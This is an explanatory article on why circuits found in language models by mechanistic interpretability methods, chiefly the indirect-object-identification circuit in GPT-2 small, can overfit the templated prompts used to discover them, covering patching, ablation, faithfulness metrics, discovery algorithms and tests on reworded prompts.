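# Overfitting of discovered circuits to templated prompt datasets

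## What is a circuit, and how is one found from template prompts?

A circuit is a small part of a language model that researchers claim produces the model's behaviour on one particular task. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which algorithms a trained neural network runs by examining and altering its internal parts. Researchers have proposed circuits for narrow tasks such as completing a sentence with the right name and choosing a year later than a given one.

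Researchers need many examples of a task to find its circuit, and they usually generate them with a script that fills the slots in a few sentence templates with names, places or numbers. They then judge the circuit by its faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit on its own reproduces the whole model's score on such prompts. A circuit can do well on this measure and still misdescribe what the model does when the same task is worded differently. Such a circuit has overfitted its templates, much as a statistical model can fit the quirks of its sample.

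### The model as a graph

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. Nearly all large language models today are transformers. A transformer keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) describes the residual stream as a main channel that the model's components read and modify. These components are attention heads, which copy information from the current and earlier positions to the current one, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks, which transform the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the stream.

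Since the residual stream is a sum, each component's input is the sum of what all the earlier components wrote. The model can therefore be drawn as a graph, with heads and MLP blocks as nodes and an edge from each component to every later one. An experimenter can then change what one head receives from another without changing any other connection. Most of this work uses GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in it. A circuit is a subgraph made up of some of the model's nodes and edges, running from the input to the logits.

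### The standard example: indirect object identification

The most studied circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The task, indirect object identification (IOI), is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The prompt names the subject, John, twice and the indirect object, Mary, once.

Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates. A typical one is "After [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE], [B] gave a [OBJECT] to [A]", where the model has to supply the last [A]. The names come from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects come from a hand-made list of 20 common words. Each template has a BABA version, as above, with the subject first, and an ABBA version, with the first two names swapped. This gives 297,000 prompts (15 templates × 2 name orders × 9,900 ordered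 pairs of names) before the places and objects vary.

GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject on 99.3% of 100,000 such prompts. The usual measure of performance is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

Wang and colleagues proposed that the model follows a three-step algorithm:

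1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Drop any name that occurs more than once.
3. Output the name that remains.

They attributed the steps to 26 attention heads in seven classes. *Duplicate token heads* attend from the second "John" to the first and signal that the name has occurred before. *Induction heads* produce the same signal in another way. These heads generally continue repeated text, so if B followed A earlier, they attend to B when A recurs. Here they attend from the second "John" to the word after the first "John", using information about "John" that *previous token heads* have copied to that word. *S-inhibition heads* ("S" for subject) act at the last word of the prompt, read the duplication signal from the second "John", and steer the next class of heads away from that name. *Name mover heads*, also at the last word, attend to the earlier names and copy what they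 attend to into the output. Because attention to both "John"s is suppressed, they mostly copy "Mary".

The other two classes are negative and backup name movers. Negative name movers push the output away from the name they attend to, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes. Backup name movers do little until an experimenter disables the regular name movers, and then they take over their role. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

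The S-inhibition heads send two signals, one for which name to avoid and one for where that name appeared. Wang and colleagues altered each signal separately and fitted the results with a weighted sum, with weights of 2.31 for position and 0.99 for the name, so the model relies more on where the repeated name appeared than on which name it was. The position signal seems to be relative, since a longer opening that kept the two occurrences of the name equally far apart left the logit difference almost unchanged (3.56 before, 3.57 after). That distance is the same in all prompts that share a template and name order.

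### Clean prompts, counterfactual prompts and patching

Researchers learn which components matter by changing something inside the model and observing the effect on its output. The main technique is activation patching, which replaces a component's output (its activation) in one run with its value from another run. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates this with three runs. The first uses the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activations. The second uses "The Colosseum is in" as a baseline. The third repeats the Colosseum prompt but inserts one saved activation from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks.

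Circuit studies pair a clean prompt, on which the model performs the task, with a counterfactual (or "corrupted") prompt, which lacks the information the task needs. For IOI, Wang and colleagues filled the same templates with three unrelated names, so no name is repeated and there is no right answer. Hanna and colleagues changed only the second occurrence of the repeated name, for example replacing the second "John" with "Sally", which leaves "John" and "Mary" about equally likely.

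Patching traces only what differs between the two prompts, so the choice of counterfactual determines what it can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list several ways to corrupt an IOI sentence. Replacing the names while keeping the grammar shows where the model represents the names. Swapping who gives and who receives traces both the identity and the position of the indirect object. Swapping the order of the first two names along with the giver keeps the indirect object in the same position, so patching finds its identity but misses its position. Changing every name catches the most, and they recommend this kind of broad variation for confirming a circuit.

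The result also depends on the direction of patching. Patching clean activations into a counterfactual run shows what suffices to restore the behaviour, while patching counterfactual activations into a clean run shows what the behaviour needs. These tests can give different results. For example, if either of two heads can do a job alone, breaking one of them changes nothing, so a test of necessity misses both. The backup name movers cause this kind of problem.

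### Ablating everything outside the circuit

Researchers find a candidate circuit by patching one activation at a time. To test it, they ablate the rest of the model by replacing the output of everything outside the circuit, then check whether the model can still do the task. They can choose among several replacement values.

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero, effectively deleting the component. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from it, since later components may depend on an earlier component's average output. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over a reference set of prompts, and resample ablation substitutes its output on one counterfactual prompt. Mean and resample ablation are gentler, and they are also selective. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that both methods delete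 information that varies across the reference prompts and preserve whatever is constant.

For IOI, Wang and colleagues took their averages over the three-name prompts, separately for each template. The fifth word may be a verb in one template and a name in another, so an average across templates would mix different grammatical roles. But a head outside the circuit, though nominally switched off, still supplies whatever its output has in common across that template's sentences, so the circuit has to work out which name to output but not what kind of sentence it is in.

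Other choices include whether to ablate whole components or single edges, and whether to do so at every token position or only some. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same set of choices. Wang and colleagues, for example, described their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes. When Miller and colleagues varied these choices on existing circuits, the faithfulness scores changed considerably. A faithfulness score therefore depends on the procedure and the prompts as well as the circuit.

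### Two formulas for faithfulness

Write $m(G)$ for the full model's average score on the task, usually the logit difference, and $m(C)$ for the score with everything outside the circuit ablated. The simpler formula is the plain ratio:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)}{m(G)}$$

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) re-ran the IOI circuit on ordinary IOI prompts. The circuit's logit difference was 3.119, or 89.5% of the model's 3.484. Wang and colleagues had reported 87% for the same circuit.

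The second formula, which Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use along with Hanna and colleagues, first subtracts a baseline:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(\varnothing)$ is the score of the empty circuit, with every edge ablated. That is the same as running the model on the counterfactual prompt and scoring it against the clean prompt's answer. A score of 0 now means the circuit does no better than the empty circuit, and 1 means it matches the model.

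The baseline can change the number quite a bit. Keep the 3.119 and 3.484 from above. If the counterfactual leaves the two names equally likely, $m(\varnothing)$ is 0 and the formulas agree at 0.895. Suppose instead that the counterfactual swaps the roles of the names, so that the model prefers the wrong one by the same margin, and $m(\varnothing)$ is −3.484. The score becomes (3.119 + 3.484) / (3.484 + 3.484) = 0.948. (In a real experiment $m(C)$ would move as well, since the counterfactual also supplies the replacement activations.)

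Neither score has to lie between 0 and 1. Either score exceeds 1 when the circuit beats the model, which isn't a success because the aim is to match the model. This can happen when a circuit omits components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers. It can also happen when the prompts change. On one variant that mentions the indirect object three times, Nainani and colleagues measured 3.174 for the IOI circuit and 1.227 for the model, a ratio of about 2.59. The normalised score falls below 0 when the circuit does worse than the empty circuit. For example, an addition circuit that Rai and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored −0.17 on an unrelated task, recalling which object is in which box.

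A circuit with a high faithfulness score can also be missing parts. If a model contains two separate mechanisms that each suffice for the task, a circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness, meaning whether the circuit and the model still agree after knocking out the same heads in both. Their circuit passed for randomly chosen sets of heads and for whole classes of heads. It failed when they searched for the sets that made the circuit and the model disagree most, where the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

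Logit difference looks at two tokens only. Some researchers instead use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the full probability distributions over the next token:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{t} P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

If $P$ is the model's output distribution and $Q$ is the circuit's, the divergence is 0 when both give every token the same probability, and it grows as they differ more. It doesn't require defining right and wrong answers, so it suits any task, but it also penalises a circuit for differences unrelated to the two names.

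### How the algorithms choose edges

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand, working backwards from the output. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, broke this kind of work into three steps: pick a behaviour with a dataset and a metric, decide how finely to divide the model, and patch repeatedly until only the necessary parts remain. They automated the third step with an algorithm called ACDC, which starts from the full graph and moves from the output towards the input. At each component, it replaces the activation of each incoming edge in turn with its value on the counterfactual prompt, and measures the KL divergence from the full model, averaged over the dataset. If the divergence rises by less than a threshold τ, ACDC removes the edge permanently. A higher τ gives a smaller circuit. For the "Greater-Than"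 task, in which GPT-2 small must finish "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. The method takes a lot of compute because it tests every edge separately.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the tests at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, take the change in an edge's activation between the clean and the counterfactual prompt and multiply it by the gradient of the metric, meaning the rate at which the metric responds to small changes there:

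$$\text{score}(e) \approx (z' - z)^{\top} \nabla L$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are the clean and counterfactual activations, and $L$ is the metric. Two forward passes and one backward pass yield a score for every edge. The method averages the scores over all prompt pairs, ranks the edges by absolute value and keeps the top *k*. The scores are linear approximations of the true patching effects, and sometimes rough ones. On a task about completing Python documentation, EAP's scores correlated only weakly with the true effects (R² = 0.27). Still, on average across three tasks, EAP recovered the circuits humans had found better than ACDC did.

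EAP fails where the gradient is zero. Hanna and colleagues addressed this with EAP-IG ("integrated gradients"), which averages the gradient over several blends of the counterfactual and clean inputs (five, in their experiments). An edge can then get a nonzero score even if the gradient is zero at the clean prompt, as long as it is nonzero at some of the blends. EAP-IG can also use KL divergence as the metric. Plain EAP can't, because the divergence of the unaltered model from itself is 0, its minimum, so the gradient there is zero. Hanna and colleagues built the circuit with a greedy search over the scored edges, because taking the top *n* gave less faithful circuits. They aimed for 1–2% of the edges and at least 85% of the model's performance.

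Edge pruning finds a circuit by gradient descent. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues freeze the model's weights and give each edge a mask between 0 and 1. An edge carries its clean activation at 1, its counterfactual activation at 0, and a mixture of the two in between. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together to minimise the KL divergence between circuit and model on a training set, with a penalty that pushes towards a target sparsity. The method then rounds every mask to 0 or 1, and the edges at 1 form the circuit. Because the masks are trained jointly, the method can take account of interactions between edges, which one-at-a-time scores miss. Bhaskar and colleagues also note that earlier studies had evaluated their methods on the same examples used to find the circuits. They split their own data, and for IOI used 200 prompts to train,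 200 to validate and 36,084 to test.

Each of these methods reduces a whole dataset to a single list of edges. ACDC averages the divergence over the prompts, EAP and EAP-IG average the scores, and edge pruning fits one set of masks to all the prompts together. An edge that shifts the logit difference by 1.5 on one template out of 15 and has no effect on the rest averages 0.1, so it ranks below an edge that contributes 0.2 on every template. Rai and colleagues object that the procedure assumes the model handles every prompt in the set the same way, when it should test this. The procedure doesn't check the assumption, and it can't return two circuits if the assumption is false.

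### Why researchers use templates

Templates make all of this much easier. Patching copies an activation from a given position in one prompt to the same position in another, so the two prompts have to line up token by token. Wang and colleagues chose only names, places and objects that are one token long so that their averages would align. Templates also make counterfactuals easy to write. If a name is swapped and nothing else in the sentence changes, any effect must come from the name. With natural text, someone would have to write a matching counterfactual for each sentence, and it might also differ in unintended ways. Templates can also generate as many prompts as needed, which matters when a method averages over hundreds of prompts or trains on thousands.

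Scoring is also simple. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a later study of GPT-2 small on the same task, uses IOI because the answer is a single token, the template varies along controlled dimensions, and there is an existing literature to compare results with. Having earlier results to compare with tends to keep a dataset in use once it has become standard.

Such a dataset can be less varied than its size suggests. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on an IOI dataset with a single template. Wang and colleagues' 15 templates are more varied, but all of them introduce the two people as a pair joined by "and" and end with "to". Thirteen describe someone giving something, and the other two describe someone saying something. Six open with "Then". None uses the passive voice or introduces a third person.

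## What does it mean for a circuit to overfit its prompts?

Researchers usually name a circuit after a task rather than the prompts they found it on. Wang and colleagues worked from 15 sentence templates, but the name "IOI circuit" suggests that the circuit identifies indirect objects in general. Whether a circuit has overfitted depends on what its discoverers claim for it. A circuit overfits when it scores higher on the discovery set than on other prompts that the claim covers.

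"Overstates" needs some care, because faithfulness can exceed 1. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, use *unfaithfulness*, the distance of the score from 1:

$$U = |1 - \text{faithfulness}|$$

The amount of overfitting is then $U$ on the claimed prompts minus $U$ on the discovery set. For example, if a circuit scored 0.95 on its discovery set and 1.40 on reworded prompts, its raw score would be higher on the reworded prompts, but $U$ would rise from 0.05 to 0.40, so it would have overfitted by 0.35.

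If the discoverers had claimed only that the circuit explains the model on their template, the reworded prompts would fall outside the claim and the 0.40 would not be evidence against it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistics in the field, asks researchers to state the scope of each claim, including the behaviour and inputs it covers, for this kind of reason. Narrowing a claim far enough always removes the overfitting, but it also removes most of the interest, since few people care how GPT-2 small completes one particular sentence.

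A low score on new wording isn't always a sign of overfitting. Some versions of a task may be hard to capture with a small circuit, whatever prompts are used to find it. Rai and colleagues allow for this by comparing the transferred circuit with one they find directly on the new variant. If, hypothetically, the variant's own circuit scores 0.80 and the transferred one scores 0.75, the choice of discovery prompts accounts for only 0.05 of the shortfall.

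### An early demonstration

The same pattern had already appeared in a related kind of simplification. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) simplified the inside of single attention heads, rather than looking for circuits, and checked whether the simplified model still behaved like the original.

Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on strings of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket and nesting up to 10 deep. To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the most recent one that is still open. An attention head does this by comparing a query vector at the current position with key vectors at earlier positions. They reduced these vectors to fewer dimensions, chosen using 1,000 training sequences. With only four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly all the same predictions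 as the original on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing had occurred in training. On new patterns, the original remained close to perfect, but the simplified model's predictions differed considerably from the original's.

Another simplification erred in the opposite direction. It forced the head to put all its attention on the highest-scoring position, a change that uses no data. The simplified model matched the original except on strings nested more deeply than those in the training set, where it was slightly more accurate. Anyone relying on it would have overestimated the original's accuracy on those strings.

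Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with four-layer models trained on Java functions. The simplified heads agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, though deeper nesting in Java made no visible difference. The gap was especially large when the model had to repeat a word from earlier in the function. On these predictions, simplifying one head cut agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages. That head appeared to be an induction head, a type also found in the IOI circuit.

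They suggest two explanations. The dimensions may be suited to the data used to choose them, in which case more varied data would close the gap. Alternatively, a feature may matter for generalisation but account for little of the variation between vectors, so the simplification drops it even if the data contain it. They studied small models and simplified one component at a time, so the result is more a warning about circuits than direct evidence about them.

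### Circuit discovery as estimation

To see where overfitting comes from in circuits, it helps to treat discovery as a statistical estimate. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, set this out explicitly. For an edge $e$, a clean prompt $x$ and a counterfactual prompt $x'$, the edge's effect on that one pair is

$$S(e, x, x') = Y(x \text{ with } e \text{ patched from } x') - Y(x)$$

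where $Y$ is the metric, such as the logit difference. The edge's true score is the average effect over a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of prompt pairs:

$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}_{(x, x') \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[S(e, x, x')]$$

Nobody can run the model on every pair in $\mathcal{D}$, so a researcher averages over a finite sample to get an estimate $\hat{S}(e)$. A selection rule, such as a threshold or a top-*k* cut, then turns the estimates into a circuit.

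An edge has a true score only relative to a specified $\mathcal{D}$, which includes the counterfactuals as well as the prompts. Replacing the second "John" with "Sally" therefore defines a different score than replacing all the names, even for the same edge and the same clean sentences. Because the rule selects on $\hat{S}$ rather than $\mu$, it also tends to select edges whose estimates happen to be too large.

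In practice the prompts come from a template generator while the claim concerns a task, so there are really two distributions. The error in an edge's score splits accordingly:

$$\hat{S}(e) - \mu_e^{\text{claim}} = \big(\hat{S}(e) - \mu_e^{\text{generator}}\big) + \big(\mu_e^{\text{generator}} - \mu_e^{\text{claim}}\big)$$

The first bracket is sampling noise, which shrinks towards zero with more prompts from the generator, while the second doesn't depend on the number of prompts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly separates estimation error from a mismatch between the measured quantity and the claim.

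The mismatch can arise in two ways. The circuit may depend on features that have nothing to do with the task but appear in every prompt from the template. Or the model may use another mechanism on other prompts, in which case the circuit is a good estimate of the mechanism for the templated prompts, but the claim is too broad.

### Noise from too few prompts

Suppose a model has 30,000 edges, roughly as many as GPT-2 small, and every edge's true effect is zero. Each edge's measured effect varies around zero from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of 1. A researcher averages over $n$ prompts and keeps every edge whose average is above 0.3 or below −0.3.

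With 100 prompts, the average has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$, so the threshold is three standard errors from zero. A normally distributed quantity is at least that far from its mean with probability 0.0027, and 30,000 × 0.0027 = 81. The circuit will therefore have about 81 edges, none of which has any effect on average. With 50 prompts, the expected number of false edges rises to about 1,000. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error falls to 0.032, the threshold is 9.5 standard errors from zero, and the expected number of false edges is effectively zero.

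Noise also pushes some real edges below the threshold. An edge with a true score of 0.4 misses it about one time in six with 100 prompts, and less than one time in a thousand with 1,000. A method that uses a threshold can return no edges, whereas one that keeps the top 300 returns 300 even if none of them are real.

The dead salmon in the position paper's title refers to an example of this mistake. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found points in the salmon's brain that appeared to predict the people's emotions. The researchers had tested many points without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

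Fresh prompts from the same generator expose this kind of error, so a random held-out split works well for detecting it. The 81 false edges have discovery scores averaging about 0.33 in size, because discovery kept only edges with large scores, and on a new sample their average falls to about zero.

Most edges in a trained model probably do very little on any prompt, so their scores would vary much less than in the example and fewer would pass by chance. But the edges that matter are noisy. When Méloux and colleagues computed exact effects in GPT-2 small, an edge's standard deviation across prompts was often about half its mean, and with EAP's approximate scores it often exceeded the mean. They also found that circuits changed substantially under bootstrap resampling. Wu and colleagues call this *resampling variance*. They reduced it with an estimator that weights the gradient at each step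 between the counterfactual and clean inputs by how far the edge's activation moves in that step, whereas integrated gradients weights every step equally.

The test score is also noisy. Rai and colleagues use 200 test prompts per variant and estimate a noise floor for each, which is how much two measurements of the same circuit's faithfulness can differ through resampling alone. They count a transfer as a failure only when the shortfall exceeds the larger of the two variants' noise floors.

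### Features that every prompt in a template shares

Adding prompts doesn't help when they all share the same peculiarity. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the second "John" comes six tokens after the first. A head that always attended six tokens back would find the first "John" on every prompt with this template and name order, whatever the names. It would look like a detector of repeated names, but it would fail if the prompt said "went to the big store", because the extra word would put the two names seven tokens apart.

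A second invented example puts numbers on this. Suppose an edge's effect on a prompt is the sum of its true score, a shift that depends on the template, and prompt-level noise. The shifts have standard deviation $s_a$ across templates and the noise has standard deviation $s_e$. If a researcher draws $T$ templates at random from those the claim covers and spreads $n$ prompts evenly over them, the variance of the average is

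$$\text{Var}(\hat{S}) = \frac{s_a^2}{T} + \frac{s_e^2}{n}$$

Let $s_a = 0.2$, $s_e = 1$ and $n = 1{,}000$. With one template, the variance is 0.04 + 0.001 = 0.041, so the standard error is about 0.20. With fifteen templates, the variance is 0.0027 + 0.001 = 0.0037, so the standard error is about 0.06. Raising $n$ to 100,000 with one template leaves the standard error at about 0.20, because the first term of the variance doesn't depend on $n$.

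Suppose the researcher randomly splits the 1,000 prompts from the single template into two halves. The averages of the two halves typically differ by only about 0.06 ($\sqrt{1/500 + 1/500}$), but both may be wrong by 0.2 in the same direction. Both halves contain the same template shift, which cancels when the researcher compares them, so no random split of one template can reveal the first term.

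The shift also affects which edges get selected. Suppose all 30,000 edges from the earlier example have a shift of this size and an average effect of zero across templates. With a threshold of 0.3 and 1,000 prompts from one template, about 4,150 edges pass. With fifteen templates, almost certainly none do. The 4,150 aren't flukes, since each of them really does have an effect on that template. They are errors only if the claim extends to other templates. (It is unlikely that every edge in a real model is so sensitive to wording, so the number is an upper range for the effect, not a forecast.)

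The figure of 0.06 also depends on treating the fifteen templates as a random sample of the wordings the claim covers, and the IOI templates are too alike for that. If similar templates have similar shifts, fifteen of them may give only as much information as a few independent ones.

Measuring the template's effect on a circuit requires changing the template and knowing how much the circuit would have changed anyway. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of language models that grade text, compares the edge overlap between circuits from original and reworded prompts with a baseline, the overlap between circuits from two halves of the same data. For one task in Qwen2.5-7B, the Jaccard overlap was 74.9% after the instruction was reworded, against 65–70% between halves and under 5% for random edges. Rewording the instruction therefore changed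 the circuit no more than resampling did. Renaming the field labels in the prompt lowered the overlap by a further 10 to 25 points, and in the worst case left about as much overlap as between circuits for different tasks. The size of the template effect thus depends on which part of the template changes.

### How ablation hides what the prompts share

Shared features also affect the replacement values in an ablation. Write a head's output on a prompt $x$ from template $t$ as

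$$z(x) = c_t + v(x)$$

where $c_t$ is the same for every prompt from the template and $v(x)$ varies with the names. Mean ablation over prompts from the same template replaces $z(x)$ with $c_t + \bar{v}$, so $c_t$ survives. It might encode that the sentence is about giving, that the next word should be a name, or where in the sentence the second clause begins. The circuit then doesn't need to contain the parts of the model that work this out.

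Resample ablation has the same effect when the counterfactual comes from the same template. An edge that carries only information that is constant across the template has the same activation on both prompts. Patching it changes nothing and its EAP score is exactly zero, so the algorithm leaves it out of the circuit. The omission doesn't lower the faithfulness score, because the faithfulness test patches in the same constant.

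Changing the template may not reveal the gap either. If the researcher recomputes the averages on the new template, the ablated heads supply its constants, and the circuit can still score well without being able to produce those constants itself.

Miller and colleagues show the consequences in a model whose algorithm is known. They use Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer without training. One such model outputs, at each position, the proportion of previous characters that are "x". Its attention head needs the position of each token, which it receives through an edge from the input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the edge belongs in the circuit. Resample ablation replaces the information with an identical copy, because positions are the same in every input, so the edge can be left out.

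Conmy and colleagues had counted the edge as part of the correct circuit, but their three algorithms used or approximated resample ablation, and none fully recovered that circuit. Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit as the edges needed under resample ablation, and switched two of the algorithms from ablating nodes to ablating edges. All three then recovered it perfectly. Miller and colleagues conclude that prompts alone don't determine a best circuit, because the ablation partly defines the task. For IOI, they recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation if it should include only the choice between names, given that the model will output one.

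The published IOI circuit's scores depend heavily on the ablation method. Ablating edges rather than heads gave substantially higher scores than the original method, and resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. The version closest to what Wang and colleagues claimed, with specific edges at specific token positions, had a median score well over 100%. Scores also rose steadily with the number of three-name prompts used to compute the mean. Wang and colleagues had used about seven per template, so their replacement values also contained some sampling noise.

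Mean ablation can still produce a legitimate finding, such as a circuit that picks the right name when the template supplies everything else. That circuit is overfitted only when someone describes it as the way the model identifies indirect objects.

### When the model works differently on other prompts

Even with unlimited prompts and a well-chosen ablation, a circuit can fail on new wording because the model processes that wording differently. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a circuit for one prompt at a time by finding which outputs of earlier components cause a head to attend where it does. For example, the IOI circuits it found in GPT-2 small fell cleanly into two clusters, one for ABBA prompts and one for BABA prompts.

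One of the name mover heads (head 9 in layer 9) copies the answer in both BABA and ABBA prompts, but finds it differently. In BABA prompts the indirect object is the second name, and four earlier heads mark it with a signal that Franco and colleagues describe as "second item in a parallel pair". In ABBA prompts the indirect object comes first, so that signal can't pick it out, and the head relies on more general cues about repeated or mirrored structure. An automated pipeline wrote these descriptions using a language model, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive, but the clustering doesn't depend on them. In Pythia-160M, another small model, circuits grouped by surface wording more than by name order.

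Whether this counts as overfitting depends on how detailed the claim is. The claim that the head moves the name holds in both orders. A claim about which signal determines where the head attends, if based only on BABA prompts, would hold for those prompts but not for ABBA ones. Testing more BABA prompts would make the researcher more confident in that claim without revealing the error.

Using more templates doesn't fully solve this problem. Suppose a model has two mechanisms with no edges in common and uses each on half the templates. If each edge contributes 0.8 where the model uses it and 0 elsewhere, it averages 0.4 overall. With a threshold of 0.3, the discovered circuit contains both mechanisms. That circuit may be faithful on every template, but it doesn't describe what the model does on any of them. With four such mechanisms, each used on a quarter of the templates, every edge averages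 0.2 and the circuit is empty.

Wu and colleagues think real models are often like this. They separate resampling variance from *rephrasing variance*, the change in a circuit when the wording changes, and their improved estimator reduces only resampling variance. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on subject-verb agreement, the task of matching a singular or plural verb to a noun. In GPT-2 small, the templates formed two groups, and circuits overlapped heavily within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. Like Rai and colleagues, they object to assuming a single circuit per task, and they also argue that a comprehensive task circuit may be unattainable because the number of possible templates is unlimited. Different edges don't prove different computations, but sampling noise can't easily explain the near-absence of overlap between groups when circuits within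 each group agree so well.

Wu and colleagues propose defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. Under that definition, a circuit can't be too narrow for its task, but researchers still have to determine which prompts belong to the task. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way yet to tell which templates share a circuit, so for now researchers have to test the circuit on other prompts.

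## Does the circuit for indirect object identification hold on changed prompts?

The published IOI algorithm drops every name that occurs more than once and outputs the name that remains. An ordinary IOI prompt repeats only the subject's name, so the indirect object's name remains. If a prompt repeats the indirect object's name as well, the algorithm should fail, because it drops both names and has nothing to output. Wang and colleagues tested the whole model on such prompts in 2022, and Nainani and colleagues tested the circuit on them in 2024.

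### Prompts that repeat both names

Wang and colleagues tested whether knowing the circuit would help them write prompts on which GPT-2 small fails. They inserted a short, unrelated sentence that mentions the indirect object again, such as "Mary had a good day", into their templates. The standard example then becomes something like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary was tired. John gave a drink to".

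The extra mention lowered the model's average logit difference from 3.55 to 1.23 and the probability it gave to the right name from 0.49 to 0.36. The model ranked the subject above the indirect object on 0.7% of ordinary prompts and 23.4% of these prompts. As a control, Wang and colleagues used the same inserted sentences with the subject's name, so that "John" occurred three times and "Mary" once. The model did slightly better on those prompts than on ordinary ones, with a logit difference of 3.64 and an error rate of 0.4%. The drop in performance therefore came from repeating the indirect object rather than from adding a sentence.

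The algorithm correctly predicted that the model would do worse on these prompts, but it overestimated how much worse. Once it has removed both names, the algorithm gives no reason to prefer either, so taken literally it predicts a logit difference near zero and a wrong answer about half the time. The model still gave the right name the higher logit on more than three quarters of the prompts, so it must have some way of telling the names apart that the algorithm's three steps leave out.

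Wang and colleagues noticed that on the adversarial prompts, the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the subject, attended to the second mention of the indirect object as well as the second mention of the subject. Neither the ordinary prompts nor the three-name prompts that supplied the replacement activations mention the indirect object twice, so the original analysis could not have covered this behaviour. They also conceded that someone could have found the adversarial prompts without knowing the circuit. They scored only the full model on these prompts and suggested studying the circuit's behaviour in future work.

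### The unchanged circuit on the new prompts

Nainani and colleagues took up that suggestion. They wanted to know whether GPT-2 small handles a new prompt format by using the same components in the same way, using them differently, or using other components. They defined two variants of the task, both of which repeat the subject's name twice. The indirect object's name appears twice in *DoubleIO* prompts, as in the example above, and three times in *TripleIO* prompts. The algorithm should fail on both variants, and a mechanism that suppressed the most frequent name would get TripleIO prompts wrong.

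They scored Wang and colleagues' published circuit, unchanged, on 200 prompts of each kind. Faithfulness here is the ratio of the circuit's average logit difference to the model's.

| Score | Ordinary IOI | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model's logit difference | 3.484 | 2.118 | 1.227 |
| Circuit's logit difference | 3.119 | 2.722 | 3.174 |
| Faithfulness | 0.895 | 1.285 | 2.586 |

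The circuit still worked on both variants. Its logit difference was slightly below its ordinary level on DoubleIO and at that level on TripleIO. The full model's logit difference fell by about 40% on DoubleIO and about 65% on TripleIO. On TripleIO prompts, the full model made the right name about 3.4 times as likely as the wrong one, down from about 33 times on ordinary prompts, while the circuit made it about 24 times as likely.

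Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the gaps between circuit and model, which are 0.60 on DoubleIO and 1.95 on TripleIO. If the logit difference varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 1.5, an average over 200 prompts has a standard error of about 0.1.

The direction of these ratios is more reliable than their exact values. DoubleIO prompts and Wang and colleagues' adversarial prompts name the indirect object equally often, yet the model averaged 2.118 on DoubleIO and 1.23 on the adversarial prompts. The model's difficulty must therefore depend on how a prompt introduces the extra mention as well as on the number of mentions. If the circuit had scored 2.722 on the adversarial prompts, as it did on DoubleIO, its faithfulness there would have been 2.2, compared with 1.285 on DoubleIO.

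### Why beating the model counts against a circuit

A circuit is supposed to match its model, so a score of 2.586 is a failure, and it would mislead anyone who used the circuit to predict the model's behaviour. They would expect few mistakes on TripleIO prompts. But the model got nearly one in four of the 2022 prompts wrong, and its average on those was almost exactly the same as on TripleIO.

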